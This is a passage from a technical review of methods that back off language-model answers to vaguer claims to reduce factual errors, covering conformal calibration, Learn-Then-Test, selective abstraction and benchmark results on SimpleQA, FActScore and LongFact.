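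Wang and colleagues found the opposite in a similar test. They let three smaller models reason further after the coherent method had pruned their solutions, on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. In all six combinations of model and dataset, the share of right answers that became wrong was larger than the share of wrong answers that became right. Llama-3.1-8B did especially badly on GSM8K, correcting 12% of its wrong answers and making 70% of its right ones wrong. Qwen3-4B had the best result, also on GSM8K, where the shares were 33% and 39%.

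The two tests differ in several ways. Wang and colleagues used models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, an 80% target, and a reference answer produced by another round of model reasoning. They were also comparing the method with their own alternative, which stops a solution when its calibrated risk gets too high. I can't confidently say that either side is right, but a plausible explanation is that filling gaps takes a model strong enough to have solved most of the problem anyway.

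### Answers with a single claim

A method that deletes claims can shorten a ten-claim answer gradually, but it can only keep a one-claim answer or remove it entirely. In their prompt for splitting text into claims, Mohri and Hashimoto note that a short input may yield just one claim.

Suppose a model answers 100 such questions and gets 60 right. To meet a 90% target, the procedure has to erase at least 30 of the 40 wrong answers. With a perfect score, it would erase only those 30 and keep all 60 right answers. With an uninformative score, it would have to erase 75 answers at random to remove 30 wrong ones, leaving about 15 right answers and 10 wrong ones. Real scores fall between these extremes, but each deletion still leaves the reader with no answer to that question.

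Splitting answers into smaller claims helps in some cases. "Born on March 22, 1958" could be split into the day, the month and the year, so the procedure could keep just the year. But deletion can only keep what the model has already said. If the whole answer is "Hodgenville" and the town is in doubt, the procedure can't fall back to "Kentucky", because the answer doesn't mention it.

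## Backing off a short answer to a vaguer one

Turning "Hodgenville" into "Kentucky" requires a word that the original answer doesn't contain. One source is other answers sampled from the model for the same question. If ten sampled answers name ten different towns in Kentucky, the town in any one answer is probably wrong, but the state may well be right.

### Questions with several correct answers

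An exact-match grader rejects a correct but vaguer answer. Adding that answer to the accepted list gives it the same credit as the more specific one. Yona and colleagues give the example of a question about where the Guildhall School of Music and Drama has its headquarters. A benchmark that accepts both "Barbican Centre" and "London" scores them equally.

Yona and colleagues use an ordered list instead. The first level holds the most specific correct answers, and each later level is coarser. An answer is accurate if it matches any level. If the most specific level it matches is number i, its informativeness is

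exp(−c(i − 1)),

and a wrong answer or "I don't know" scores 0. The constant c sets how quickly the value falls. With c = 0.5, "Barbican Centre" scores 1, "London" 0.61 and "UK" 0.37. The score depends only on the position in the list, so it treats the step from a building to a city like the step from a city to a country.

One dataset lists answers to each question from most to least specific. It builds on EntityQuestions, which turns Wikidata facts into questions using templates such as "Where was [X] born?" A Google model, PaLM 2-L, wrote the coarser answers using short Wikidata descriptions. For the actress Fiona Lewis's birthplace, the list is Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex, England. The dataset has 12,452 questions, most with three levels. In a manual check of 124 questions, every answer was correct. About 6% included a trivial answer, such as "a music label" for the label that represents a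 singer, and in 9% the levels were out of order or one repeated another.

### Combining sampled answers

Yona and colleagues also proposed Decoding with Response Aggregation, a way to produce coarser answers. The method samples several answers to the question, then uses a second prompt to extract what they have in common, or to return "I don't know" if they share nothing meaningful. For example, three different birthdays in 1958 for Mark Bils become "1958". Sampling more answers, or sampling at a higher temperature, produces more disagreement and therefore vaguer results.

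They compared this with greedy decoding, where the model always picks the likeliest next word, and with prompts that allow the model to decline. These are the approximate results for the medium-sized PaLM 2 model, with the first row worked out by subtraction:

| Share of questions | Greedy decoding | Allowed to decline | Response aggregation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct at the finest level | 45% | 39% | 37% |
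| Correct but coarser | 5% | 5% | 20% |
| No answer | 0% | 20% | 7% |
| Wrong | 50% | 36% | 36% |

Aggregation removes about as many errors as declining does, but it leaves far fewer questions unanswered.

The paper's abstract reports that the method improves accuracy by nearly 20 points. That figure, which corresponds to the 20% in the second row, is the difference between accepting the same aggregated answers at any level and accepting them only at the finest level. The improvement over greedy decoding is smaller. Half of the greedy answers are correct at some level, compared with about 61% of the aggregated answers, excluding refusals.

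Yona and colleagues report that informativeness also rose. That result depends on how much a coarse answer is worth, because aggregation also coarsens some answers that were right at the finest level. If every coarse answer is worth w, greedy decoding scores 0.45 + 0.05w and aggregation scores 0.37 + 0.20w, so aggregation scores higher only when w is above about 0.53. At 0.6, the value Huang and colleagues give a coarsened claim, the two are almost level, at 0.48 and 0.49. It is more certain that aggregation loses less information than declining to answer, which scores 0.39 + 0.05w, less than aggregation whenever w is above about 0.13.

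The gain was largest for obscure subjects. As subjects became less well known, accuracy at the finest level fell steeply, while accuracy over all levels flattened out. Yona and colleagues take this to mean that models have some knowledge of rare subjects, but in less detail. But a coarse answer is also easier to guess. They acknowledge that a model could answer "Russia" because a name sounds Russian, and such a guess would score the same as an answer based on knowledge of the person.

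Aggregation's settings make answers vaguer or more specific, but nothing links them to a target probability of being correct. A single outlying sample can also make the answer much vaguer. If a fourth sample for Bils had given 1931, a statement supported by all four could be no more precise than "the twentieth century".

### Growing a set of answers outward

Conformal linguistic calibration, a method from Jiang and colleagues, can leave out stray samples. It uses calibration questions to set how many of the samples an answer should cover. In their experiments, Llama 3 8B, a small open model that Meta released in 2024, answers each question 100 times. GPT-4o, a much larger model from OpenAI, then writes the vaguer versions.

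The first step is to group sampled answers that mean the same thing, such as "NYC" and "New York City". One model call lists the distinct answers, and a similarity score is used to match each sample to one of them. On average, 20 samples produce about nine distinct answers, and 100 samples produce about 24. The number of samples in a group is called its multiplicity, and the original answer comes from the group with the highest multiplicity.

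The procedure then adds groups to that answer one or a few at a time. Jiang and colleagues illustrate the order with the question "When did Brexit happen?" Suppose that the 100 samples divide into 45 for 2020, 30 for 2016, 15 for 2019, 6 for 2017 and 4 for 2018 (these counts are invented). The procedure first adds 2019, the most similar answer, even though 2016 is more common. A claim that covered 2020 and 2016 but excluded the years between them would have to be something like "Brexit happened in a leap year".

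| Years in the set | Samples covered | A claim that fits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 45 | "Brexit happened in 2020." |
| 2019–2020 | 60 | "Brexit happened after 2018." |
| 2018–2020 | 64 | "Brexit happened after 2017." |
| 2017–2020 | 70 | "Brexit happened after 2016." |
| 2016–2020 | 100 | "Brexit happened between 2016 and 2020." |

The procedure uses a language model to judge which answers are similar, because Jiang and colleagues found that text embeddings often misrepresent distances in space and time. Asking the model to add one group at a time would be slow when there are many groups, so the procedure works toward coverage targets of 20, 30 and so on up to 100 samples. It divides the shortfall by the average size of the remaining groups to decide how many to request. After the first row, the next target is 50. The shortfall is 5 and the four remaining groups average 13.75 samples,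 so the procedure requests one group.

GPT-4o next turns each set into a claim. The prompt describes a person who thinks the answers in the set could be right and the others are definitely wrong, and GPT-4o writes a vaguer statement of what this person believes. In the prompt's example, someone thinks the best football player ever is Pelé, Maradona or Messi, and not Ronaldo, Zidane or Cruyff. The summary is that the best player comes from South America. If the answers aren't presented as someone's beliefs, GPT-4o tends to ignore the ones it recognizes as false.

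A single number, λ, controls the back-off for every question. The procedure returns the claim for the smallest set that covers at least λ of the 100 samples. At λ = 65, the Brexit answer becomes "after 2016", although the original "2020" was right. A question where 90 samples agree keeps its specific answer at the same λ, so how vague an answer becomes depends on how much the model's samples disagree.

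When asked where the singer Pepi Litman was born, the model most often answers Kiev, which is wrong. Raising the threshold λ gives "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine", which is also wrong, because Litman came from Ternopil, in the west. Raising it further removes "central or eastern", and the grader accepts the result. Someone has to choose λ without knowing how vague the answer to each new question needs to be.

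### Choosing the level with Learn-Then-Test

Each set of sampled answers contains the previous one by construction, but the claims that GPT-4o writes about the sets may not be nested in this way. The claim for a larger set can introduce a mistake that the claim for the smaller set avoided. Jiang and colleagues therefore use Learn-Then-Test, a calibration method introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues in 2021, which does not assume that more caution means fewer errors.

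Learn-Then-Test treats each value of λ as a separate candidate and asks whether the calibration data rule out an unacceptable error rate. Let R(λ) be the true error rate at λ, over all questions of the kind in the calibration set, and let ε be the highest acceptable rate. For each λ, the method starts from the hypothesis that the setting is bad:

H_λ : R(λ) > ε.

It then computes a p-value, which bounds the probability of seeing so few calibration errors if the hypothesis were true. If λ produces an error rate of R̂ on n calibration questions, and R̂ is below ε, a simple valid choice is

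p = exp(−2n(ε − R̂)²).

If R̂ is at or above ε, p is 1. Jiang and colleagues use a sharper bound of the same kind, the Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value. A setting counts as acceptable when its p-value is small.

Testing many settings raises the chance that a bad one passes by luck. One correction is to divide the allowed probability of a mistake, δ, by the number of tests. In a hypothetical example with five settings and a δ of 10%, a setting passes only if its p-value is 0.02 or less.

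| λ | Errors on the calibration set | p-value | Certified? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 60% | 1 | No |
| 40 | 48% | 0.45 | No |
| 60 | 44% | 0.0007 | Yes |
| 80 | 51% | 1 | No |
| 100 | 30% | Below 0.0001 | Yes |

The developer can choose either certified setting and would normally take 60, which keeps more detail. The bad result at 80 doesn't affect that choice. But under the worst-case repair in conformal risk control, the result at 80 would raise the error at 60 to at least 51%, so the developer would have to use 100, the vaguest setting.

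The guarantee also takes a different form from the one in split conformal prediction. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the true error rate at the chosen setting is at most ε:

P(R(λ) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

This is more useful to a developer who has only one calibration set, since the split conformal guarantee is an average over good and bad calibration sets. But the measured error rate has to be clearly below the limit. In the example, λ = 40 fails because its error rate of 48% is too close to the 50% limit. With this p-value, the margin has to be about 4.4 percentage points for 1,000 questions and about 14 for 100. The test also assumes that the calibration questions are independent draws from the same source as the new questions, which is a slightly stronger assumption than exchangeability.

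Learn-Then-Test can fail to certify any setting. Mohri and Hashimoto avoid this by ending every chain with the empty answer, which makes no claim that could be wrong. The chain here ends with a claim that covers all 100 samples, but that claim can still be false. If every sample gives a birthplace in Ukraine for someone born in Poland, covering more samples will not make the answer correct. A system that needs 90% correctness would need the option to abstain as a last resort.

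### Results on two sets of questions

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on Natural Questions and on SimpleQA, whose questions are deliberately difficult. On both, accuracy on new questions stayed close to the guaranteed level. That level was low on SimpleQA, where the guarantees in the first version of the paper allow error rates from 55% to 95%. The strongest guarantee is therefore that 45% of the answers are correct. Even after substantial back-off, and with a grader that accepts vague answers, a user should expect more than half of the answers to these questions to be wrong.

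They regard the close match between accuracy and the guarantee as a sign that the method avoids trivially true answers. This is weak evidence, because calibration would also produce a close match if some answers were nearly empty and the rest were false. The match does rule out every answer becoming trivial at once, since accuracy would then jump well above the guarantee.

They also compared the method with abstention, using the number of times the most common answer appeared among the samples as the confidence score. On SimpleQA, their method had much higher accuracy at the same percentage of back-off. On Natural Questions, abstention did not improve accuracy steadily and became unstable when the model declined most questions. However, the percentage measures different things for the two methods. At 60%, abstention withholds six answers in ten and leaves the others fully specific, while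 the vaguer claims cover 60% of the sampled answers on average. These may remove different amounts of information, so the comparison can't show which method leaves the reader better informed.

A separate experiment measured information directly, scoring each claim by its negative log probability given what the question already reveals. Less predictable claims therefore count as more informative. This is close to the Wikidata measure from Goren and colleagues, but uses a model's probability estimate instead of counts. Before scoring, another model replaced people's names with "PersonX" so that the estimator couldn't use information it had learned about them.

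As λ rose, accuracy gradually increased and information gradually decreased. Simply asking Llama 3 to make the answer vaguer until it reached a stated confidence did not produce this gradual trade-off. Its rewrites easily collapsed into claims that conveyed little. The samples seem to help by showing the model which details are in doubt, so it doesn't have to guess what to remove.

### A model trained to rewrite claims

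The full procedure needs 100 samples and several calls to GPT-4o for each question, so Jiang and colleagues used its output to train Llama 3 8B to rewrite a claim in one step. They used 2,042 examples from SimpleQA and 1,728 from Natural Questions. Each example contained a claim, a confidence level in words and the vaguer claim that the full procedure produced at a matching λ. They trained one version on these examples alone and two more with preference optimization, which also trains the model to favor the intended rewrite over others.

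The rewriters were tested on claims from biographies, and each rewritten claim was checked against Wikipedia. The confidence levels were "guess", "somewhat confident", "confident" and "certain". All three trained versions produced a larger share of supported claims as the level rose, while the untrained model did not follow the levels consistently. This is encouraging because the training data contained no biographies, but it comes with no guarantee because the thresholds were set on a different kind of question.

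Their printed examples vary a good deal in quality:

| Original claim | "Somewhat confident" | "Confident" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kadegaon is in the Kolhapur district. | Unchanged | It is in a district of Maharashtra, India. |
| Tadashi Imai died in 1999. | He died between the 1960s and 2000. | The date of his death is uncertain or not specifically known. |
| Carl Rackemann played 10 One-Day Internationals. | The number could be any positive integer from 0 to 143. | The number is a positive integer. |
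| Zia Fatehabadi used the "radif", a kind of refrain, in his poems. | His use of it is a traditional element of classical Urdu poetry. | Using it is a traditional feature of classical Urdu poetry. |

The first rewrite coarsens the answer correctly. In the second row, the middle version is true, because Imai, a Japanese film director, died in 1991. The last version is false, because his date of death is well known. The rewriter has replaced a vague statement about Imai with one about what people know. This may come from the training data, which GPT-4o wrote by describing the beliefs of an imaginary person. One rewrite of another birth date adds "or they are unsure of his birthdate", where "they" seems to be that person.

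The claims in the other two rows lose nearly all their content. One says that a cricketer played a positive number of matches, which readers would already assume, and the last claim, about the radif, no longer mentions the poet. The claim from the first version that someone was born "on a day that is not a typical or common birthdate" also loses nearly everything. Another rewrite removes the wrong part of the claim. The original says that the actor Ernie Dingo played Jacko in the television series *The Sullivans*. At the "confident" level, it says that the actor who became known as Jacko is an Australian entertainer, which keeps the doubtful role and removes Dingo's name.

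These are selected examples, so they don't show how common each problem is, but they make the higher scores hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues filtered out trivial claims before the check but did not report how much information the rewritten biographies kept.

### Does a small model beat GPT-4o?

Jiang and colleagues say that their approach allows a 7B model to outperform GPT-4o on SimpleQA by answering less specifically, though their experiments used the 8B model. The strongest correctness guarantee for the small model's vaguer answers was 45%, above GPT-4o's score of 38.2%. The claim is otherwise accurate, but the comparison is little evidence of which system knows more or is more useful.

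The two systems answer at different levels of detail. GPT-4o has to name the city where Litman was born, while the small model gets credit for the country. The modified grading prompt tells the grader to accept even vaguer answers, such as "something" for "lion" and "somebody wrote it" for the author of *The Great Gatsby*. A program that answered "something" to every question could therefore score close to 100% with no knowledge.

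A rough score that accounts for detail gives 1 to a fully specific correct answer, 0 to a wrong one, and partial credit to a vaguer correct one. GPT-4o averages 0.382 per question on this score. A system that is right 45% of the time matches this only if its correct answers keep at least 85% of their information on average. By the Wikidata measure, even replacing "London" with "England" keeps only about 70%. The small model would probably score lower than GPT-4o, although some of its answers stay specific and the exact result depends on the measure.

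GPT-4o also helped the small model by writing the vaguer claims. It was prompted to describe the samples faithfully without correcting them, but a set of answers usually has several features in common, and GPT-4o's own knowledge may have influenced which one it chose. The questions also put GPT-4o at a disadvantage, since the benchmark's creators selected them to be hard for its predecessor, GPT-4. A fairer test would have GPT-4o back off from its own samples, then compare the two systems' accuracy at equal information.

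Newer models have passed both scores with specific answers. Google DeepMind (2025) reported 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro on SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 of the questions, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Accuracy on this benchmark also depends on how often a model guesses when it is unsure. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the test independently, reports in *SimpleQA Verified* that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%. In August 2026, Epoch AI began telling models to treat the test as a guessing game, which cut the average refusal rate from 15% to under 1%. This instruction makes the scores a better measure of knowledge, but it encourages models to guess a specific answer instead of backing off to a vaguer one.

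Models still make errors on factual questions. In October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on AA-Omniscience, a different test of knowledge and hallucination (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026), with a score of 54 on a scale from −100 to +100 (Tom's Hardware, *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, 2026). Results from Llama 3 8B may not hold for such models, because the method relies on disagreement between samples, and a stronger model may give the same wrong answer nearly every time, as GPT-5-mini did with one of its false claims in mathematics. If 95 of 100 samples agree on the wrong town, the procedure will return that town at any λ up to 95.

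## Backing off claim by claim in a long answer

A biography written by a language model can easily contain 50 claims, and only some of them are doubtful. Selective abstraction, a method from Goren and colleagues, makes the doubtful claims less specific and leaves the rest unchanged. The model rates its own claims and writes the vaguer versions, so the method doesn't need repeated samples.

### The procedure

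The same model does every step, in fresh sessions:

1. It answers the request as usual.
2. It splits the answer into claims, each stating one fact about one named entity.
3. It rates its confidence in every claim from 0 to 100. For each claim below the threshold, it writes a sequence of ever vaguer versions and rates those too.
4. The procedure selects the most specific version that scores above the threshold, or drops the claim if no version does.
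5. The model merges the selected versions into prose.

In the third step, the model is prompted to make the smallest possible generalization each time. It may change only one detail at a time, starting with the one it is least confident about, and each version must follow logically from the one before. It stops when the next version would be trivial. This gives between four and five versions per claim on average.

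One claim in gpt-oss-20b's biography of George Cukor is that he was born on August 4, 1899, but he was born on July 7 of that year. The versions below follow the pattern in the prompt. The scores are invented, but they lead to the same choices as in the biographies that Goren and colleagues print.

| Version | Score | True? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Born on August 4, 1899 | 45 | No |
| Born in August 1899 | 50 | No |
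| Born in 1899 | 70 | Yes |
| Born in the 1890s | 99 | Yes |
| Born in the nineteenth century | 100 | Yes |

At thresholds of 75 and 98, the biography gives Cukor's birth date as the 1890s. A threshold of 60 would have kept the year, which was correct. Deletion would have removed the birth date at all three thresholds.

Coarsening helps less when a claim is wrong at every useful level of detail. The same biography gives Cukor's date of death as August 1993, ten years too late, so the less specific "1993" and "the 1990s" are also false. At the highest threshold, the only claim left about his death is that "Cukor was an older adult" at the end of his life.

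The model's scores for the vaguer versions depend on its score for the original claim, because the prompt includes that score and an instruction that a more general version should score higher. This keeps the scores from falling as the claims get vaguer, but a score can rise because of the instruction, even if the model has no further information about the vaguer version.

The procedure leaves a false claim unchanged if its score is very high. For example, Qwen3-4B generated the claim that the Oakland Raiders picked the football player Darrius Heyward-Bey 14th in the 2009 draft. They picked him seventh, but the procedure keeps the claim even at a threshold of 99.

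The sequences are mostly sound. Goren and colleagues checked 582 steps from 150 sequences by hand and found that in 96.2% of the steps, the new version of the claim was less specific than the previous one and followed from it. Another 2.6% of the steps changed some other part of the claim, and in 1.2% the new version did not follow from the previous one. These 22 flawed steps affected at most about 15% of the sequences.

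### How much it improves on deletion

The tests used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, its open models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. The models wrote 183 biographies for FActScore and answered 76 questions from LongFact, a benchmark that asks for long factual answers on 38 subjects. An AI agent searched Wikipedia for evidence of each claim and marked the claim as unsupported if it found none. On 500 claims that a person also labeled, the person agreed with 92% of the agent's "supported" labels, and the agent found 90% of the claims that the person marked as supported.

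The first comparison method, deletion, used the same claims and scores but dropped every claim that scored below the threshold. The second, one-step rewriting, gave the model each doubtful claim with its score and asked it to remove or generalize whatever was uncertain, without an ordered sequence. The table shows how much smaller the area under the risk-coverage curve was with selective abstraction than with these methods. A smaller area means fewer unsupported claims for the same amount of retained information.

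| Model | Gain over deletion, FActScore | Gain over deletion, LongFact | Gain over one-step rewriting, FActScore | Gain over one-step rewriting, LongFact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.6% | 10.7% | 17.3% | 13.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.3% | 20.4% | −0.4% | 7.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 16.8% | 14.0% | 11.3% | 12.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 14.2% | 11.3% | 3.1% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.5% | 9.9% | 4.3% | 5.1% |
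| Average | 20.7% | 13.2% | 7.1% | 8.3% |

Coarsening beat deletion in all ten cases. Its margin over one-step rewriting is much smaller, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from rewriting doubtful claims at all rather than from the ordered sequence. But the two sets of percentages are for different ranges of coverage, so subtracting one from the other would be misleading.

These improvements are relative, and the largest is partly due to a small starting value. GPT-5.2's area on FActScore fell from 0.116 to 0.075, a drop of about 0.04. The area for gpt-oss-120b fell by 0.16, a smaller percentage decrease despite the larger absolute drop.

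Goren and colleagues computed their confidence intervals by resampling individual claims. This ignores that errors cluster within answers, so the intervals are probably too narrow. For gpt-oss-20b on FActScore, the reported gain of 11.3% over one-step rewriting lies outside its interval of 16.4% to 23.0%, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. If the interval is right, the average gain would be closer to 9% than 7%.

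Some of the gain over deletion may come from how the measures count claims. Risk gives every claim equal weight, while coverage weights claims by their information. Suppose an answer has ten equally informative claims, four of them false. Deleting two of the false ones leaves two errors in eight claims, a risk of 25% at 80% coverage. Replacing those two with true statements that carry almost no information leaves two errors in ten claims, a risk of 20% at about the same coverage. The risk is a fifth lower, though the reader has learned almost nothing more. The instruction to stop before a version becomes trivial limits this effect, but the line about Cukor being an older adult suggests that some of it remains.

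#### Simpler alternatives

A developer could also ask the model to revise its whole answer in one pass, removing or generalizing anything uncertain. At the same coverage, risk was 11.2 percentage points higher with this method than with selective abstraction on FActScore, and 4.5 points higher on LongFact. Repeating the revision several times widened the gap. But for GPT-5.2 on LongFact, one revision did about as well as selective abstraction (the gap was 0.04 points), and for gpt-oss-20b it did slightly better. A single prompt may be enough for some models and subjects.

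The single prompt lacks a working control over risk. When Goren and colleagues told two models to include only information they were at least 10%, 50% or 90% confident in, the three settings gave similar results, and risk did not fall consistently as the threshold rose. They also adapted the response aggregation of Yona and colleagues to long answers by merging five samples into one text. Its risk was 16 points higher on FActScore and 26 points higher on LongFact.

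#### The choice of score

Selective abstraction depends on the claim scores just as deletion does. For gpt-oss-120b's biographies, stated confidence was higher for a true claim than for a false one 74% of the time. For the best score based on the probabilities of the words, the figure was 69%, and its area was about 18% larger. A third score, the probability that the model assigns to "True" when asked whether a claim is true, was higher for the true claim 35% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

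With the word-probability score, coarsening reduced the area by 26.8% compared with deletion, almost exactly the same advantage as with stated confidence.

### Choosing a threshold for a target risk

To meet a target risk, a developer needs a rule for setting the threshold. Goren and colleagues adapt split conformal prediction by calibrating on claims instead of whole answers. For each claim in the calibration answers, they find the lowest threshold at which the selected version is correct. This threshold is 0 if the original claim was correct. They pool the n thresholds from all the answers and apply the usual quantile rule.

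Their theorem states that the risk R at the chosen threshold θ̂ will be close to the target:

P(|R(θ̂) − α| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

The margin ε shrinks as n grows. R is the chance that the selected version of one new claim is wrong, so this guarantee is much weaker than a guarantee that the whole answer is correct.

The theorem assumes that the calibration claims and the new claim are exchangeable. This is doubtful because errors cluster within answers. If one claim in a biography needs a high threshold, many of the others may too. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) describes the same problem with pupils sampled from several classrooms. Pupils in the same class tend to resemble each other, so a new pupil from a new class is not exchangeable with the pooled sample, even if the classes are exchangeable with each other.

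The experiments used 30% of the prompts for calibration, or about 55 biographies with some 50 claims each. If the resulting 2,750 claims were independent, the true risk for a 20% target would have a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points across calibration sets. If all the claims in a biography needed the same threshold, there would in effect be only 55 cases, and the standard deviation would be about 5 points. The real figure is presumably between the two, so an ε computed from the number of claims is too small.

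Lee and colleagues offer a repair that needs only exchangeable groups, with exchangeable members inside each group. Applied here, K calibration answers would each get a total weight of 1/(K + 1), split equally among their claims. The remaining 1/(K + 1) goes to the most cautious setting, and the threshold is the weighted quantile. A random claim from a new answer is then correct with probability at least 1 − α. If values from different answers never tie, the probability is also at most

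1 − α + 2/(K + 1).

This slack is 3.6 points with 55 biographies and 8.3 points with the 23 or so LongFact answers available for calibration. It depends only on the number of answers, so longer answers don't reduce it. The weighting also stops long answers from dominating the threshold. If half the prompts produced 90 claims each and the other half produced 10 each, 90% of the pooled claims would come from long answers, although a user is equally likely to get a short one.

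Two other assumptions matter less. The proof requires every claim to have a different threshold value, but all the originally correct claims share the value 0. If 90% of claims are already correct and the target risk is 20%, the rule will choose a threshold of 0 and the risk will stay near 10%. The two-sided statement is then false, but only because the risk is below the target. The rule also records the first correct threshold without checking that every higher one is correct. A flawed rewrite could therefore break the guarantee, but the manual check suggests that this would be uncommon.

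The average risk over 500 runs on each benchmark was close to the target, with some variation between runs. Thresholds calibrated on LongFact also gave roughly the intended risk on FActScore, especially for low targets. These are averages, so they give little indication of how far off the risk might be with a single calibration set.

### Reconstruction, usefulness and cost

The selected claims still have to be turned into readable prose. To check this step, Goren and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol compare 500 rebuilt answers with the claims that went into them. By majority vote of three judgments, the rebuilt answers kept 95.6% of the claims in full and 2.0% in part, omitted 2.1%, and changed the meaning of 0.2%. The changed claims number 46 and could affect up to 9% of the answers, which matters to a developer who wants whole answers to be correct.

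Rewriting one claim can also make another unclear. In ten biographies by gpt-oss-120b, Goren and colleagues found 114 cases where one claim relied on another for context. The dependent claim became unclear at some threshold in only four of these cases, perhaps because related claims tend to get similar scores.

A clear claim can still mislead once its context is removed. Qwen3-30B's answer about the Ice Bucket Challenge, a 2014 charity campaign, originally stated that it raised $115 million in eight weeks and an additional $2.8 million during the 2010s. At a threshold of 90, the answer omits the first figure and states only that the campaign "generated $2.8 million in the 2010s". A reader would conclude that the campaign raised about a fortieth of the actual total. A judge that checks each claim separately doesn't count the loss of the word "additional" as an error.

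#### Which answer is more useful

Goren and colleagues also asked GPT-5.6 Sol to choose the more useful answer in each of 100 pairs, without telling it which answer was the original. They let it look up facts and told it to consider both correctness and detail.

| Model that wrote the answers | Backed-off answer preferred | Tie | Original preferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-120b | 18 | 2 | 0 |
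| gpt-oss-20b | 15 | 4 | 1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| All | 58 | 21 | 21 |

A person who judged 30 of the pairs agreed with the majority verdict on 25. The result for GPT-5.2 is notable because this model had the largest percentage gain over deletion on FActScore. Its original answers contained few errors, so in many pairs both versions were about equally correct and the original had more detail. Twenty pairs is a small sample, but a split of 12 to 3 would be unusual if the two versions were equally useful. GPT-5.2 is now a year old, and newer models that make fewer errors would presumably gain even less from this editing at the same thresholds.

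#### Time

Each doubtful claim needs its own calls to the model, so the procedure is slow. These are the times for ten biographies on one graphics processor, with the calls for different claims running in parallel:

| Model and method | Seconds per answer | Risk | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-120b, low reasoning effort | 109 | 80.9% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120b, high reasoning effort | 231 | 79.3% | 100% |
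| gpt-oss-120b, low effort, threshold 80 | 281 | 64.2% | 75.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning effort | 9 | 91.8% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20b, high reasoning effort | 89 | 80.1% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort, threshold 20 | 80 | 80.0% | 62.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort, threshold 80 | 80 | 63.9% | 35.9% |

For the larger model, extra reasoning barely reduced the risk, so backing off was the better use of time. For the smaller one, extra reasoning brought the risk to the same level as a threshold of 20 in about the same time, without losing any content. A developer should probably try to improve a poor first answer before making it less specific. Even at a threshold of 80, most of the remaining claims from either model lacked support.

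Training could remove the extra steps. Ellinger and Groh fine-tuned four models to give the most specific answer that at least 16 of 20 samples supported, or to say "I don't know" if the samples had too little in common. Accuracy on questions about dates rose by 9 to 42 percentage points, with true but less specific answers counted as correct. So far this training covers only questions about a single fact.

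### Keep, coarsen or omit

Huang and colleagues' simpler system, compositional selective specificity, has just one coarser version per claim. It scores each version by comparing it with the available evidence, rather than by asking the model how confident it is. The comparison combines a language model's judgment with simpler signals such as matching words and names.

The system keeps the original claim if its score passes a first threshold. Otherwise it uses the coarser version if that version's score passes a second threshold, and omits the claim if neither passes. One variant fixes the thresholds at 0.78 and 0.58, while the main method sets the pair by calibration.

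For each possible pair of thresholds, the calibration data give n claims that stay in the answers, of which k lack support. The observed rate k/n could be low by luck, so Huang and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, a standard limit on how high the true rate could plausibly be. It is the rate p that satisfies

P(Bin(n, p) ≤ k) = δ,

where Bin(n, p) is the number of errors in n independent claims that each have probability p of being wrong. With δ = 0.05, a true rate above the bound would produce so few errors less than 5% of the time. The system considers only pairs whose bound is below 10%, and among these it picks the one with the highest utility score.

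With no errors among n claims, the bound is 1 − δ^(1/n), which falls below 10% at 29 claims. With 100 claims, a pair passes if at most four lack support.

Huang and colleagues call this a conservative calibration rule, not a full guarantee, because it compares many pairs on the same data. The 5% limit on the chance of passing a bad pair holds only for a single pair chosen in advance.

Dividing δ by the number of pairs, as Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) do in *Learn then Test*, would correct this. With 100 pairs, it would allow only one unsupported claim in 100 instead of four. A less conservative option is to fix an order before looking at the calibration data, test the pairs one by one at the full 5%, and stop at the first failure. Pairs of thresholds have no obvious order, so *Learn then Test* suggests learning an order from a separate part of the data.

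Even after correcting for the number of pairs, the Clopper–Pearson bound would still treat related claims as independent. This problem is smaller here than with 50-claim biographies, because the answers in the main experiment contained only about five claims each.

Neither issue is likely to have affected the main results much, because the 10% limit was loose. Only 7.7% of the claims in the original answers lacked support, so with more than about 500 calibration claims, even keeping every claim would have met the limit. In effect, the calibration just selected the thresholds with the best utility.

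### What coarsening added on LongFact

The main experiment used GPT-5.4's answers to all 2,280 LongFact prompts. Huang and colleagues divided the prompts into five parts and tested each part with scores and thresholds fitted on the other four. The last row of the table shows how the system could perform with perfect information about which versions had support.

| Policy | Claims left (of 11,705) | Share with support | Retention | Utility |
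| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original answers | 11,705 | 92.3% | 1.000 | 0.846 |
| Abstain on whole answers | 7,365 | 98.3% | 0.629 | 0.607 |
| Delete claims | 10,823 | 98.8% | 0.925 | 0.902 |
| Three options, fixed thresholds | 10,948 | 99.3% | 0.863 | 0.852 |
| Three options, calibrated | 11,085 | 98.7% | 0.938 | 0.913 |
| Three options, perfect knowledge | 11,056 | 100% | 0.936 | 0.936 |

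Deletion raised utility by 0.056, and the option to coarsen added another 0.011. To see why the second step is so small, one can work out how many claims the calibrated system coarsened. Let F be the number it kept unchanged and C the number it coarsened. A coarse claim counts as 0.6 in the retention figure, so

F + C = 11,085,

F + 0.6C = 0.9381 × 11,705 ≈ 10,980.

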